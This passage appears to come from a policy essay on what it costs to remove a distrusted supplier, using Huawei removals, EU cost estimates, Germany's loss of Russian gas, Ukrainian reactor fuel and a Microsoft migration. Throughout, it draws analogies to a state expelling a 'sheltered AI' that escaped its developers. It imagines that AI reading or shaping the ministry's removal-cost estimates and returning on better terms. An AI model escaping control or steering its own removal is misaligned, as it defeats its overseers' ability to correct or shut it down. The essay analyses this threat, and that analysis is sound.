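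The deadline for clearing the masts is much later, at the end of 2027. This makes removal cheaper because equipment wears out anyway. In an invented example that ignores labour, an operator installs a radio unit in 2019 for £100,000 and expects to replace it after ten years. Removing it in 2021 wastes eight years of use, worth £80,000, while removing it in 2027 wastes only two, worth £20,000. With enough time, rip and replace becomes ordinary replacement with a different supplier. The drawback is that the country uses equipment it distrusts for another six years.

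### Why Germany let the antennas stay

Germany acted later and required less. By common estimates, Huawei had supplied more than half of the radio equipment in Germany's 5G networks, so removing all of it would have meant rebuilding much of the country's mobile network. The government negotiated separately with the established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, and announced contracts with all three in July 2024. According to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024), the operators must stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems in the rest of the network.

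A management system is the software an operator uses to configure and update its base stations from a central office. Someone who controlled it might be able to disrupt thousands of base stations at once, whereas tampering with a single antenna affects one neighbourhood. The contracts require operators to replace this software but not the antennas it manages, so they can avoid most of the rooftop and hillside visits that have taken the American carriers so long.

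Germany is trying to take away the supplier's most dangerous powers first and leave the equipment that would be expensive to replace. This is an example of the staged removal that might suit a host with a high removal cost. It is debatable whether this makes the network safe enough, because the antennas and radio units contain their own software and need updates and spare parts. If Huawei keeps supplying these, the operators will still depend on the company for as long as they keep the equipment.

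Replacing only the management software may be awkward too. If the main parts of a radio network have to come from the same vendor, as Rosenworcel said in 2019, another company's software won't automatically work with Huawei's antennas. That may be one reason the operators got more than five years. The ministry also agreed to set up a forum with operators and manufacturers to discuss subjects that include open interfaces, the technical standards that would let different companies' equipment work together.

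Nancy Faeser, then the interior minister, called the agreement "clear and strict". The contracts also benefited the operators by ending the ministry's investigation of their Chinese components. The ministry announced no compensation, so the operators were left with the cost. German officials have since discussed using public money to remove more of the equipment. A proposal for the European Union would go further than the German contracts, but its cost is disputed.

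### What the three removals have in common

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Law of March 2020 | Ban of July 2020 | Contracts of July 2024 |
| Who had the equipment | Mostly small rural carriers | BT and other large operators | The three established national operators |
| Time allowed at first | One year from the first payment | 2½ years for the core, 7½ for the rest of 5G | 2½ years for the core, 5½ for management systems |
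| Known delay | Most deadlines moved to May 2026, then many to November 2026 or later | Core deadline moved by 11 months, then missed by BT | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Cost | $4.98 billion approved | Up to £2 billion expected, including delay | No figure announced with the contracts |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, for most of it | Operators | Operators, so far |

Britain and Germany both prioritized removing Huawei from the core of their networks, where a distrusted supplier is most dangerous and crews can reach the equipment most easily. A host removing a sheltered AI may not have that advantage, because the ministry where the AI could do the most damage might also be the one least able to manage without it.

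The American programme has no separate deadline for the core. Its carriers have to replace everything, and they are much smaller than BT. The FCC approved $4.7 billion in costs for small carriers, or about $55 million for each of the 85 organisations. Costs varied widely, but a carrier with 100,000 subscribers and an average bill would have to pay $550 per subscriber. BT's £500 million, spread over five years, is about half a per cent of its revenue each year. BT could pay for the work itself, but many of the American carriers would have gone out of business, so the American government had to pay.

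Governments that didn't pay for removal gave operators more time instead. British and German operators got years to use up equipment they had already bought. Congress tried to get a quick removal while paying for only part of it, and the carriers took the extra years anyway.

Companies also had some reason to wait to see whether the orders would last. In 2019 Rosenworcel complained that the American government had already reversed a ban on ZTE and might trade away its security aims again in negotiations with China. The Commerce Department had just extended, for the third time, a licence that let American companies keep doing business with suppliers the FCC wanted removed. Britain changed its policy on Huawei within six months. Each reversal made the next order less believable, and a carrier that replaced its network early might have spent the money for nothing.

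All these deadlines came out of bargaining over money and disruption. They reflect how quickly governments chose to remove Huawei while keeping phone service running. A government that accepted outages could go much faster. In a war, for example, engineers could switch off a Huawei core in an afternoon if losing the service were acceptable.

A government that wanted a working replacement quickly could eliminate some of the delays. It could overrule a zoning board, cut short a 51-month permit, move a bird's nest, send technicians into apartments without waiting for residents to reply, and put its own orders ahead of the data centres'. But it could not produce a part that no factory had made yet, or get a barge to a remote Alaskan village in January. NfinityLink's new supplier needed up to 12 months to deliver one set of core equipment, and an emergency order might not have shortened that by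 much unless someone had a spare set in a warehouse.

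## Why do estimates of the same removal differ so widely?

The FCC could check American carriers' costs against their invoices. A government still deciding whether to order a removal has only estimates. For one removal now under discussion in Europe, the highest estimate is about thirty times the lowest.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the Commission could designate a country as high-risk and then restrict components from suppliers under that country's control. The law would cover sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing. Mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers, chiefly Huawei and ZTE, including much of the radio equipment that Germany's contracts let operators keep.

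The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost to mobile operators at €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years. In July, GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) estimated €30–40 billion. The highest figure, about €368 billion, comes from *A Huge Cost of “Guardrails”* by the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU (CCCEU). It relies on modelling by the accountancy firm KPMG, but notes that the policy positions are the chamber's own.

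All three organizations behind the estimates have a stake in the result. The Commission wrote the proposal and wants it passed. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Seven operator groups that might have to pay for the removal commissioned its study and supplied the data. Two months earlier, Connect Europe and GSMA Europe had complained of "unprecedented" burdens on operators in their *Joint views on the CSA2 proposal* (2026). Huawei also belongs to the GSMA, as CybersecAsia's *Questions over industry influence surface as EU considers forced removal* (2026) reports. The CCCEU represents Chinese companies and openly opposes the law.

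| | European Commission | GSMA Intelligence | CCCEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | €10–13 billion | €30–40 billion | €368 billion |
| What it covers | 5G radio and core equipment | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | 18 sectors, from energy to health |
| Telecoms part | All of it | All of it, with €16–22 billion for mobile | €57.4 billion |
| Losses beyond replacing equipment | Not in the total | Higher future prices, estimated separately | About 60 per cent of the total |
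| Who paid for or published it | The body proposing the law | Seven operator groups | A chamber opposing the law |

### From €12 billion to €35 billion

Most of the gap between the first two estimates comes from their difference in scope, as Huang (2026) observed in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official estimate*. GSMA Intelligence's central estimate of €35 billion includes €5 billion for fixed broadband and €11 billion for transport networks, which carry traffic between sites. The Commission left both out. For mobile networks alone, GSMA Intelligence's central estimate is €19 billion, 1.6 times the midpoint of the Commission's range, which is about €11.6 billion.

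The European Commission didn't count base stations. It started from what operators spent in 2024, which was €5.3 billion on 5G radio equipment and €0.9 billion on 5G cores. It assumed that they had spent the same on radio equipment every year since 2019, and the same on cores since 2023, and would continue until 2027. It then assumed that high-risk suppliers received 40 per cent of the money at first and 32 per cent from 2023:

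- 2019–2022: 40% × €5.3 billion × 4 years = €8.5 billion
- 2023–2027: 32% × €6.2 billion × 5 years = about €10 billion

The equipment comes to €18.5 billion, or €6.2 billion for each of the three years of removal. Operators would have replaced 10–15 per cent of it every year anyway, so the Commission subtracted €1.9–2.8 billion a year and arrived at €3.4–4.3 billion a year.

These numbers are rough, and the Commission acknowledges that its total is probably too high because it used 2024 spending for earlier years. Its main text includes the cost of labour and of removing the old equipment, but the annex with the calculation lists installation, training and decommissioning as possible extras. The European Parliament's research service thought the Commission had made a strong case for reform but found several gaps in the analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity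 Act impact assessment gaps*.

GSMA Intelligence instead asked its seven sponsoring operators what replacing their own equipment would cost. The sponsors were Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone, which together have 258 million of the EU's 588 million mobile connections. Each worked from a common list that included base stations, cores and management systems but not passive antennas, batteries or cabinets. They counted purchase and installation but left out the remaining book value of the old equipment and any disruption to service.

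GSMA Intelligence then estimated the cost for the other operators in two ways. For its upper figure, it assumed that they would pay the same amount per mobile connection as the seven groups, about €42. For its lower figure, it used a database of network launches. It assigned the full €42 to operators that had launched a network with a high-risk vendor's equipment in the past ten years, and zero to those that had used only other vendors. Where the database had no information, it used the average of those two groups. This brought the average for the whole EU down to €30.

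The upper figure is probably too high, because 71 per cent of the surveyed operators had launched a network with high-risk equipment, compared with 51 per cent of the others. The lower figure is also rough, because the database records whether a vendor is present but not how much it supplied. An operator with Huawei equipment in a tenth of its base stations therefore counts the same as one that uses only Huawei. The appendix also sorts 409 million mobile connections into the three groups, although only 330 million remain outside the survey.

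The Commission's total is €18.5 billion before it subtracts the cost of equipment that operators would have replaced anyway, which is almost the same as GSMA Intelligence's €19 billion for mobile. The match is partly luck, since the Commission counted only 5G equipment and GSMA Intelligence's list was longer. But GSMA Intelligence describes no such deduction, and this could account for nearly all of the remaining gap between the two estimates.

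### How much does removal add to an ordinary upgrade?

Mobile operators typically replace their equipment every seven to ten years, according to the Commission. Removing equipment early wastes only its remaining years of use, as in the example of the British radio unit.

The same reasoning works for a whole network. Suppose that equipment lasts N years, that the network contains equal amounts of every age, and that the operator stops buying from the distrusted supplier as soon as the government sets a deadline D years away. A share D/N of the equipment wears out before the deadline and adds nothing to the cost. The operator removes the remaining share, 1 − D/N, with an average of (N − D)/2 years of life left. The waste, as a fraction of the price of replacing the whole network, is:

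½ × (1 − D/N)²

If the equipment lasts ten years, immediate removal wastes 50 per cent of the price. A three-year deadline wastes 24.5 per cent, a five-year deadline 12.5 per cent and a seven-year deadline 4.5 per cent.

By this measure even the Commission's estimate is high. It subtracts the equipment that would wear out within three years but counts the rest at full price, although the operator gets new equipment that will outlast the old. For €18.5 billion of equipment with a ten-year life, the formula gives a waste of about €4.5 billion, compared with almost €13 billion under the Commission's method.

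The formula leaves out some costs. Operators have to raise the whole purchase price years earlier than they planned, by borrowing or postponing other work. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Securing Europe's Telecom Supply Chain* (2026) argues that they need not pay for everything at once from their own cash, but somebody has to provide the money. Crews and equipment may also cost more if thirty networks need them in the same three years. And because the main parts of a radio network usually have to come from one vendor, an operator may have to remove a new unit along with the old one beside it.

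Operators tend to replace a lot of equipment at once when a new standard arrives, so the ages of equipment in a real network aren't evenly spread. A removal is therefore cheapest just before an upgrade and most expensive just after it.

Strand Consult, a telecoms consultancy that has argued for years that operators should drop Chinese suppliers, published *Fact-Check*, its critique of GSMA Intelligence's report, as its own research. Timing is a central objection. Strand Consult says governments have generally told operators to stop buying the equipment and replace it as they upgrade, and that this costs little extra. It finds the Commission's estimate broadly in line with the experience of countries that have already done this.

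Its best example is Denmark. Two of the country's three mobile networks, with about 62 per cent of subscribers, relied entirely on suppliers that Strand Consult calls untrusted. Both changed supplier while modernizing their networks, and Denmark's 5G was not late. This is good evidence that a well-timed removal can be cheap. It is weaker evidence about the roughly 30 of the EU's 100 5G networks whose owners upgraded with Huawei or ZTE, because they missed the chance to switch cheaply during that upgrade and would have to remove much newer equipment.

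Many of those networks' sites are in Germany, where Strand Consult counts about 46,000 with Huawei 5G equipment and estimates that replacing it would cost €50,000 per site. It gives the total as €2.5 billion, although those figures multiply to €2.3 billion. It assigns €1.1 billion of its total to Deutsche Telekom and presents this as a manageable one-time investment. But it also says the company invests about €300 million a year in its German radio network, so the work would use up that entire budget for three years and eight months, which is longer than the proposed deadline.

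Both sides also cite BT's estimate of £500 million. The CCCEU compares the whole sum with one year's revenue, gets 2.4 per cent, and offers this as evidence that the cost was high. Strand Consult compares £100 million a year with BT's annual spending on its network, also gets 2.4 per cent, and concludes that the cost was low. BT told investors that it would mostly be bringing forward planned spending, which supports Strand Consult's argument. But BT said this in January 2020, before the British ban, so the £500 million estimate doesn't show what complete removal would cost.

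The cost of removal may fall before the law takes effect. The Commission assumed that high-risk suppliers would still receive 32 per cent of spending in 2027. Strand Consult estimates that they had about 30 per cent of European networks at the start of 2026 and expects this to fall to 20–25 per cent by 2028, partly because Poland and other countries are passing their own restrictions.

### Costs beyond the equipment

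The CCCEU's estimate of €368 billion is so much larger mainly because it covers more sectors. Only €57.4 billion of it is for telecoms. Logistics and manufacturing account for €114.6 billion and energy for €79.9 billion, with the rest in finance, public services, research and health. The draft law sets no removal deadline for the sectors outside telecoms, and the Commission says it can't estimate their costs until it has assessed particular kinds of equipment. The CCCEU assumes that companies in all 18 sectors would replace their Chinese equipment by 2030, so most of its total depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

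For telecoms, the CCCEU estimates that replacing equipment would cost €27.6 billion, less than the European operators' lowest estimate. It adds €10.6 billion for indirect losses, such as the cost of rebuilding systems and running old and new ones side by side, and €17.9 billion for social losses, such as higher bills and unemployment assistance. It also adds €1.3 billion for compensation and lawsuits.

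A government should count such losses in principle, and the Commission's estimate leaves most of them out. But some of the CCCEU's figures are hard to believe. It puts social losses across all sectors at €19.9 billion in 2026, when the law is still a draft and few companies are replacing anything. By 2030, direct losses, including spending on replacement, rise almost sixfold, but social losses rise only to €20.7 billion. If removal caused the social losses, they should grow more than this as equipment is removed.

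The CCCEU also appears to count some of the cost twice. It adds €14 billion for the remaining value of discarded equipment to €108.1 billion for new hardware. If a company replaces a €100,000 machine five years before the end of its ten-year life, it pays €100,000 now but avoids paying the same amount in five years, so it loses about €50,000. Adding the full price of the new machine to the €50,000 of value left in the old one would put the cost at €150,000.

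GSMA Intelligence estimated another lasting cost, the higher prices that operators might pay with fewer suppliers. It treated the exclusion of Huawei and ZTE as if their rivals had taken over their business. Ericsson's share of the European mobile equipment market would rise from 40 to 59 per cent and Nokia's from 25 to 37 per cent. Using a standard formula from merger analysis, GSMA Intelligence estimated that prices would rise by 24 per cent. Together with smaller increases for fixed and transport equipment, this would cost operators €8.5 billion between 2027 and 2030. GSMA Intelligence warns against adding this figure to the €30–40 billion, because the two effects interact.

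Strand Consult doubts that prices would rise this much, since Europe buys only about 12 per cent of the world's radio network equipment. It also notes that the GSMA has long wanted regulators to allow more mergers between mobile operators. GSMA Intelligence states in its report that its formula would not be suitable, on its own, for judging such mergers.

### Who tells the government what removal costs?

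The operators know the most about what removal would cost, because they know what equipment is on each mast and how old it is, whereas the Commission had to work from averages. They also have the most to gain from a high estimate, which might win them a later deadline or public money. Outsiders can't easily check their figures, because GSMA Intelligence published only averages, citing competition law.

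Estimates can differ this widely without anyone lying. An operator can accurately report the full price it will have to pay for new equipment without mentioning that it would have bought most of that equipment by 2035 anyway.

Customers can also underestimate the cost, as the American carriers did in the FCC's first survey. They had little reason to prepare careful figures before there was a fund to claim from. A government that believes a low estimate may start a removal it can't afford to finish.

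A state sheltering an AI would have the same difficulty. To find out what removal would cost, it would have to ask the ministries that use the AI, whose managers would face the disruption and take the blame for it. In the customs example, removal costs $1 billion, so it is worthwhile if the smuggling would cost the treasury $1.2 billion. But if the customs service overstates the cost by a factor of 1.6, the gap between the two European estimates for mobile networks, the government will think removal costs $1.6 billion and put up with the smuggling. It would then fail to carry out its threat to remove the AI only because it believed a wrong estimate. An AI with access to the ministry's files could read that estimate, and might have helped calculate it.

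A host could protect itself by asking for two figures, the total cost of the removal and the part it would pay only because of the removal. It could also get an estimate from a rival supplier, which would have the opposite bias. The host would probably learn more by removing the AI from one office first and keeping the invoices.

### The deadline begins to soften

By the end of September 2026, EU governments were proposing a more flexible deadline than 36 months. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites a document seen by Reuters, the time allowed could depend on the level of security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. The law was still a draft and needed approval from both the governments and the European Parliament. Strand Consult expects it to take effect in 2028, which would put the original deadline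 in about 2031.

More time could make removal much cheaper. If equipment lasts ten years, extending the deadline from three years to five cuts the waste from early replacement by about half. But this works only if operators stop buying from the supplier in the meantime, and not all have. The European Commission mentions a European operator that recently renewed its 5G core equipment contract with a high-risk supplier for another five years.

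Renewals like this make removal more expensive, because they replace equipment that was about to wear out with new equipment. An operator that doubts the government will go through with a removal has good reason to keep buying. If enough operators do so, the government will face a larger bill and have more reason to back down.

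## How did countries end other dependences on one foreign supplier?

Operators replacing Huawei can order similar equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, and most of their delays come from the number of sites crews must visit. Other dependences have ended at very different speeds. Germany lost its Russian pipeline gas in one summer. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2020 to replace Microsoft's office software and is still working on it. Ukraine began looking for an alternative to Russian nuclear fuel in 2000 and should finish switching in 2028.

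### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got about 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia in 2020. Russia's share of German gas imports was 52 per cent in 2021, according to the regulator's figures in Orient Energy Review's *Ahead of Russia, Norway emerges Germany's top gas supplier*. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied natural gas (LNG), so it couldn't simply order the same amount from somewhere else.

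After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether to stop buying Russian energy. The chief executive of BASF, the chemicals company, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that losing Russian energy would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 per cent, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of 2.5 or 3 million more unemployed.

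The German government kept buying Russian gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that many observers thought Germany went easier on Russia over Ukraine, partly because it feared losing the gas. If so, this was an example of Hirschman's influence effect.

Russia then cut the supply itself, reducing the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent in June 2022 and later to about 20 per cent. It stopped the flow completely on 31 August, and explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. The case is only partly an expulsion, because Germany had decided against removing its supplier, but it still gives some idea of what a removal would have cost.

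The cost was far below the worst forecasts. German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 and shrank by about half a per cent over the next two winter quarters. But Moll and Schularick had helped write the forecast they were judging, and GDP growth alone doesn't show the cost, since the economy might have grown faster with the gas. Other economists have put the one-year loss from the whole energy crisis at 4 per cent of GDP, which is above Bachmann and colleagues' range and a third of the most pessimistic forecast. Germany was also in recession for two years before returning to slight growth in 2025, according to Destatis (2026), the national statistics office. Expensive energy may have contributed to that recession, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Germany's other problems, such as growing competition from China.

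### How Germany filled the gap

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its normal use for those months. Extra gas from other countries made up 34 percentage points, and Germans used 20 per cent less. Together, these more than covered the loss, and some of the surplus went into storage.

Norway provided almost half of the extra gas. Much of the rest was LNG unloaded in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, then piped to Germany. Germany hurried to build its own terminals, but the first opened only in mid-December, and they contributed 3 percentage points that winter. Some of the LNG may have been Russian, as the Polish research institute OSW (2023) points out.

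Industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by close to 20 per cent, but output elsewhere in industry fell only slightly. BASF, for example, saved gas by making much less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas, at its main German plant and bringing in ammonia from its American plant and other producers. Within months of its chief executive's warning, the company told investors that the German plant could run on half its usual gas.

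Moll and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a little flexibility helps so much. Let g be the share of the usual gas that is still available and y the share of the usual output that the economy can still produce. Then

y = [α × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where α is the share of national spending that goes on imported gas, about 1 per cent, and σ measures how easily other things can take the place of gas. If σ is zero, nothing can replace gas, and losing 20 per cent of it reduces output by 20 per cent. If σ is only 0.05, the same loss of gas reduces output by 2.7 per cent.

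If Germany had not imported other gas, it would have lost the full 41 per cent, and by the same formula output would have fallen by 25 per cent with σ at 0.05. In practice σ rises with time. A glassworks can't convert its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may manage over several months.

This could explain why honest managers overestimated the damage. A manager who says a furnace can't run without gas is probably right about the furnace, but the country can still import the glass it would have made. Ministries that use a sheltered AI might make the same mistake about their own work, even if nobody is exaggerating to avoid a disruption.

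### Subsidies, weather and an earlier cut-off

Gas prices were below €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021. They averaged €127.1 in 2022 and €41 in 2023, according to the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2024). OSW puts Germany's gas import bill at €39 billion for all of 2021 and €61 billion for the first ten months of 2022, so the average monthly cost nearly doubled while the country received less gas.

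The state took over part of this cost. Suppose a household used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its annual bill would rise from €500 to €2,500. The government would credit it €1,040, which is 80 per cent of its past use multiplied by the difference between the new price and 12 cents. The household would get this amount even if it turned down the heating, and would save 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, calls good policy key to the result, because the economists' predictions assumed that people would keep a reason to save. A simple price cap would have weakened that reason.

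The help cost less than the government had expected. A Bundestag document from 2022 records a request for €200 billion to finance an energy "defence shield". According to the Bundestag's *Auswertung der Preisbremsen und Abschöpfung auf dem Energiemarkt* (2024), the government expected to spend €28.7 billion on gas price relief in 2023 but paid out about €9.6 billion, though the final accounts could still change the energy relief figures. The fund behind the shield, which also paid for electricity relief, had spent €37.6 billion in 2023 by the end of October, according to the Bundestag's *Weiterer Umgang der Bundesregierung mit dem Klima- und Transformationsfonds und dem Wirtschaftsstabilisierungsfonds* (2023). This spending moved the cost from households and companies to taxpayers, so adding it to the higher import bill would count part of the cost twice.

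Mild weather helped Germany, but how much depends on the comparison. Offshore Engineer's *German 2022 Gas Imports Fell 12.3%. Norway Helped Replace Russia* reports that temperatures in 2022 were 1.1°C above the average for the previous four years and that gas use fell by 14 per cent. Moll and colleagues instead compare 2022 with the long-term warming trend, because normal years have become warmer. By that measure, the weather saved only 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours (TWh) by which consumption fell short of the expected level. The winter of 2022–23 was slightly colder than the average of the previous four. Power stations could save almost no gas, because of faults at French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydroelectric power.

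Moll and colleagues think Germany could have stopped importing Russian gas in April 2022, before Russia cut off the supply. Germany received about 100 TWh of Russian gas between April and August, and it still had about 160 TWh in storage when the winter ended. Without the Russian gas, it would have had 60 TWh left, about a quarter of its storage capacity. This assumes people would have used the same amount of gas, although higher prices would probably have made them save more.

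By the same paper's estimate, a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 TWh to consumption, enough to use up the remaining margin. The government may well have overestimated the removal cost, as Moll and colleagues argue, but in April it couldn't know how cold the year would be, so it had some reason to want a reserve.

The adjustment went on long after the first winter. Germany declared the alert level of its gas emergency plan in June 2022 and lifted it only in July 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Current status of gas supply in Germany*. The Bundesnetzagentur's *The gas market in 2025* (2026) reports that the country still used 11.9 per cent less gas in 2025 than in 2018–2021. Most of its imports came from Norway by pipeline, and its LNG terminals handled 10.3 per cent. Germany has more suppliers than before, but it relies on the United States for about 96 per cent of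 the LNG it lands.

### Reactor fuel has to match the reactor

Ukraine has 15 Soviet-designed VVER reactors, including 13 VVER-1000s and two smaller VVER-440s. They run on fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods filled with uranium, and each reactor type needs its own assembly design. Ukraine used to buy all its fuel assemblies from Russia.

A new supplier's fuel assemblies have to match the old ones in more than shape, because operators replace only part of the fuel at a time and the two kinds spend years side by side in the reactor. Cooling water has to flow properly through both. Assemblies can also bend, which may stop the control rods that shut down the reaction from going all the way in. *Enhanced VVER-1000 Fuel Technology and Performance* describes a design by the American company Westinghouse meant to prevent this bending while remaining compatible with the competitor's fuel.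 Westinghouse had already made fuel for a VVER plant in the Czech Republic, where it didn't have to mix its assemblies with another supplier's. In Ukraine it did, and it couldn't easily get data on the Russian fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Ukraine and the United States agreed to start the work in 2000, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse signs VVER-440 fuel agreement with Ukraine*. In 2005 engineers put six test assemblies into one reactor, South Ukraine 3, whose core holds 163. *Performance of the Westinghouse WWER-1000 fuel design* (2011) reports that the six stayed in for four operating cycles of about a year each before specialists removed and examined them. Another 42 assemblies followed in 2010.

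Westinghouse then had to strengthen the design so that assemblies wouldn't catch and damage each other during loading and unloading, according to Westinghouse's *VVER-1000 Fuel Products*. The first batch of the stronger fuel went into a reactor in 2015. In July 2018, South Ukraine 3 became the first Ukrainian reactor to run entirely on the company's fuel (Westinghouse, 2018), 18 years after the project began.

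Engineering accounts for only part of that time. Ukraine's efforts became more urgent only after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, republished. By the start of 2022, six of the 15 reactors had some Westinghouse fuel. After the full-scale invasion, Ukraine cancelled further Russian deliveries but kept using fuel it had already received.

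Westinghouse had begun work on VVER-440 fuel before the invasion, and it delivered the first batch in September 2023 after what Westinghouse (2023) calls a record-setting development programme. Urgency evidently speeds development, but testing and refuelling are hard to shorten. Another supplier that repeated the VVER-1000 sequence without pause would need four years to run the test assemblies and about three more to replace a core's fuel batch by batch. Regulators could accept a shorter test, at some risk.

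Ukraine is expected to be the first country to run all its VVERs on Westinghouse fuel, in 2028, according to a 2026 status report on SpaceWar, a defence news site. Other countries are further behind. Finland has Westinghouse fuel in one of its reactors. In Bulgaria, Westinghouse supplies half the fuel in Kozloduy 5, but Kozloduy 6 had not yet received its first test assemblies of a newer design. The Czech Republic has also begun to switch. Hungary and Slovakia, which also run VVER-440s, have long relied on Russian fuel. The EU has 16 reactors of that type, according to SNEPC's *Westinghouse VVER-440 fuel loaded into reactor*, so a supplier that qualifies a design for one country has a good chance of selling it to others.

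Stored fuel gave Ukraine time to switch suppliers, much as stored gas did for Germany. A host couldn't stockpile its AI's work in the same way, because the AI can't process next month's customs declarations until they are filed.

### Taking Microsoft out of government offices

Office software looks like the easiest of the three to replace. LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, downloads in a few minutes and needs no inspector's approval. Schleswig-Holstein's parliament voted in 2020 to adopt open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The state planned to move about 25,000 computers to LibreOffice and then from Windows to the open-source system Linux by the end of 2026, according to Neowin's *25,000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows*.

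The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT* reports that by December 2025 nearly 80 per cent of workstations outside the tax administration were using LibreOffice. Linux was still in testing. The state finance ministers jointly set a separate timetable for the tax offices.

Most of the remaining 20 per cent still need Word or Excel because a specialist application depends on them, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. A program that handles permits, for example, may open Word to produce each letter. Removing Word means changing the permit program, and the state may have to wait for the company that maintains it. *Open Innovation & Open Source @ Schleswig Holstein*, a presentation by Schroedter, the state's digital minister, includes a separate task to check whether specialist applications are compatible with LibreOffice and Linux.

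File formats cause related trouble, because years of documents exist in Microsoft's formats and other governments and companies keep sending more. The state has made the Open Document Format its standard, which fixes the problem for its own new files but doesn't make anyone else switch. Slides in *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), list Access databases, OneNote notebooks and Excel macros among the things that are harder to move than ordinary documents. Staff often write macros, which are small programs inside spreadsheets, for their own use, so the IT department may discover one only when it stops working.

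Staff also needed help with the switch. The state moved 41,500 mailboxes with about 2,000 reported incidents, or about one for every 21 mailboxes. Its change managers, who help staff adapt, put in more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025, or about ten years of work for one full-time employee at 1,600 hours a year. The DIHK slides also mention that information often failed to reach employees and that several IT bodies shared responsibility.

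The financial cost seems modest by comparison. According to The Drop Times, the state put its licence savings at more than €15 million and planned to invest €9 million in 2026. If the savings recur every year, they would cover that investment in about seven months. But the figures leave out the hours clerks lose finding their way around the new software, which may cost the state more than the investment.

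Munich switched most of its office computers to Linux in a project called LiMux, but in 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows. People still disagree about whether the software or local politics was more to blame. PUPUWEB's *How can switching to LibreOffice save millions in enterprise software licensing fees* contrasts Munich with the Austrian armed forces, which recently finished moving to LibreOffice.

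Munich could return to Microsoft because the company welcomed it and new employees already knew the products. Germany can't reopen Nord Stream 1 so easily. A host that expels an AI would probably be closer to Munich's position if the AI survives elsewhere. After a bad year with the substitute, a minister might invite the AI back, perhaps on terms that favor it more.

### Why gas was fast and reactor fuel was slow

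Three variables explain much of the ranking: whether a substitute exists, whether someone must certify it, and how many people must relearn their work.

| | Russian gas in Germany | Microsoft Office in Schleswig-Holstein | Russian reactor fuel in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pipeline flow ended within 11 weeks of the first deep cut | Nearly 80% of workstations outside the tax offices in about five years | 18 years to the first full core, 28 to all reactors |
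| Substitute at the start | Yes, at a high price | Yes, free of charge | No tested design for mixed cores |
| Certification | Very little | Compatibility checks for specialist applications | Years of tests in a working reactor |
| People who must relearn | Few | Tens of thousands | Few |

Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas, so most customers noticed the price but not where their gas came from. Changing reactor fuel also affected very few people's daily work, but it took by far the longest because Westinghouse had to design a substitute and prove it was safe. In Schleswig-Holstein, the substitute software was ready from the start, but the state had to adapt its applications and retrain a large staff.

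Three cases are too few to work out how much each variable contributes. The customers also had different amounts of choice. Russia forced Germany to move quickly, whereas Schleswig-Holstein could wait until an application was ready. Physical work can also delay a removal that scores well on all three variables, as the American carriers found with Huawei's antennas.

### What the three variables mean for an AI

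A host would be in something like Germany's position if other models could do most of its AI's work. It could buy what it could from other suppliers, give up the least valuable uses, and put up with high prices for a year or two. With no substitute at all, it would be much worse off. In the gas formula, when σ is below 1, output falls to zero if an input disappears completely, however little the country used to spend on it, but Germany never came near that point.

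A state that shelters an AI because it outperforms everything on the market has probably picked a supplier with no close substitute. But a worse model could still greatly reduce the damage from losing it. Suppose an older model can do 80 per cent of the AI's work. If the AI accounts for 1 per cent of a government's spending and σ is 0.05, losing the other 20 per cent reduces output by 2.7 per cent, as in the gas example. If the AI accounts for 10 per cent of spending, the loss is about 10 per cent. The host therefore loses less by removing the AI early, while it still accounts for a small share of spending.

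Certification would matter most where a mistake could kill people, as in air traffic control or weapons. The host would have to test a replacement alongside the systems that remain. The host might also lack information about how the old AI did the job, just as Westinghouse lacked data on the Russian fuel. Much of this testing can happen in advance. The trial at South Ukraine 3 began with Westinghouse assemblies in about 4 per cent of the core, and a ministry could give a rival model 4 per cent of its cases years before any dispute. A host in a hurry could also skip the tests, as it may have mostly done when it let in an AI that had escaped its developers.

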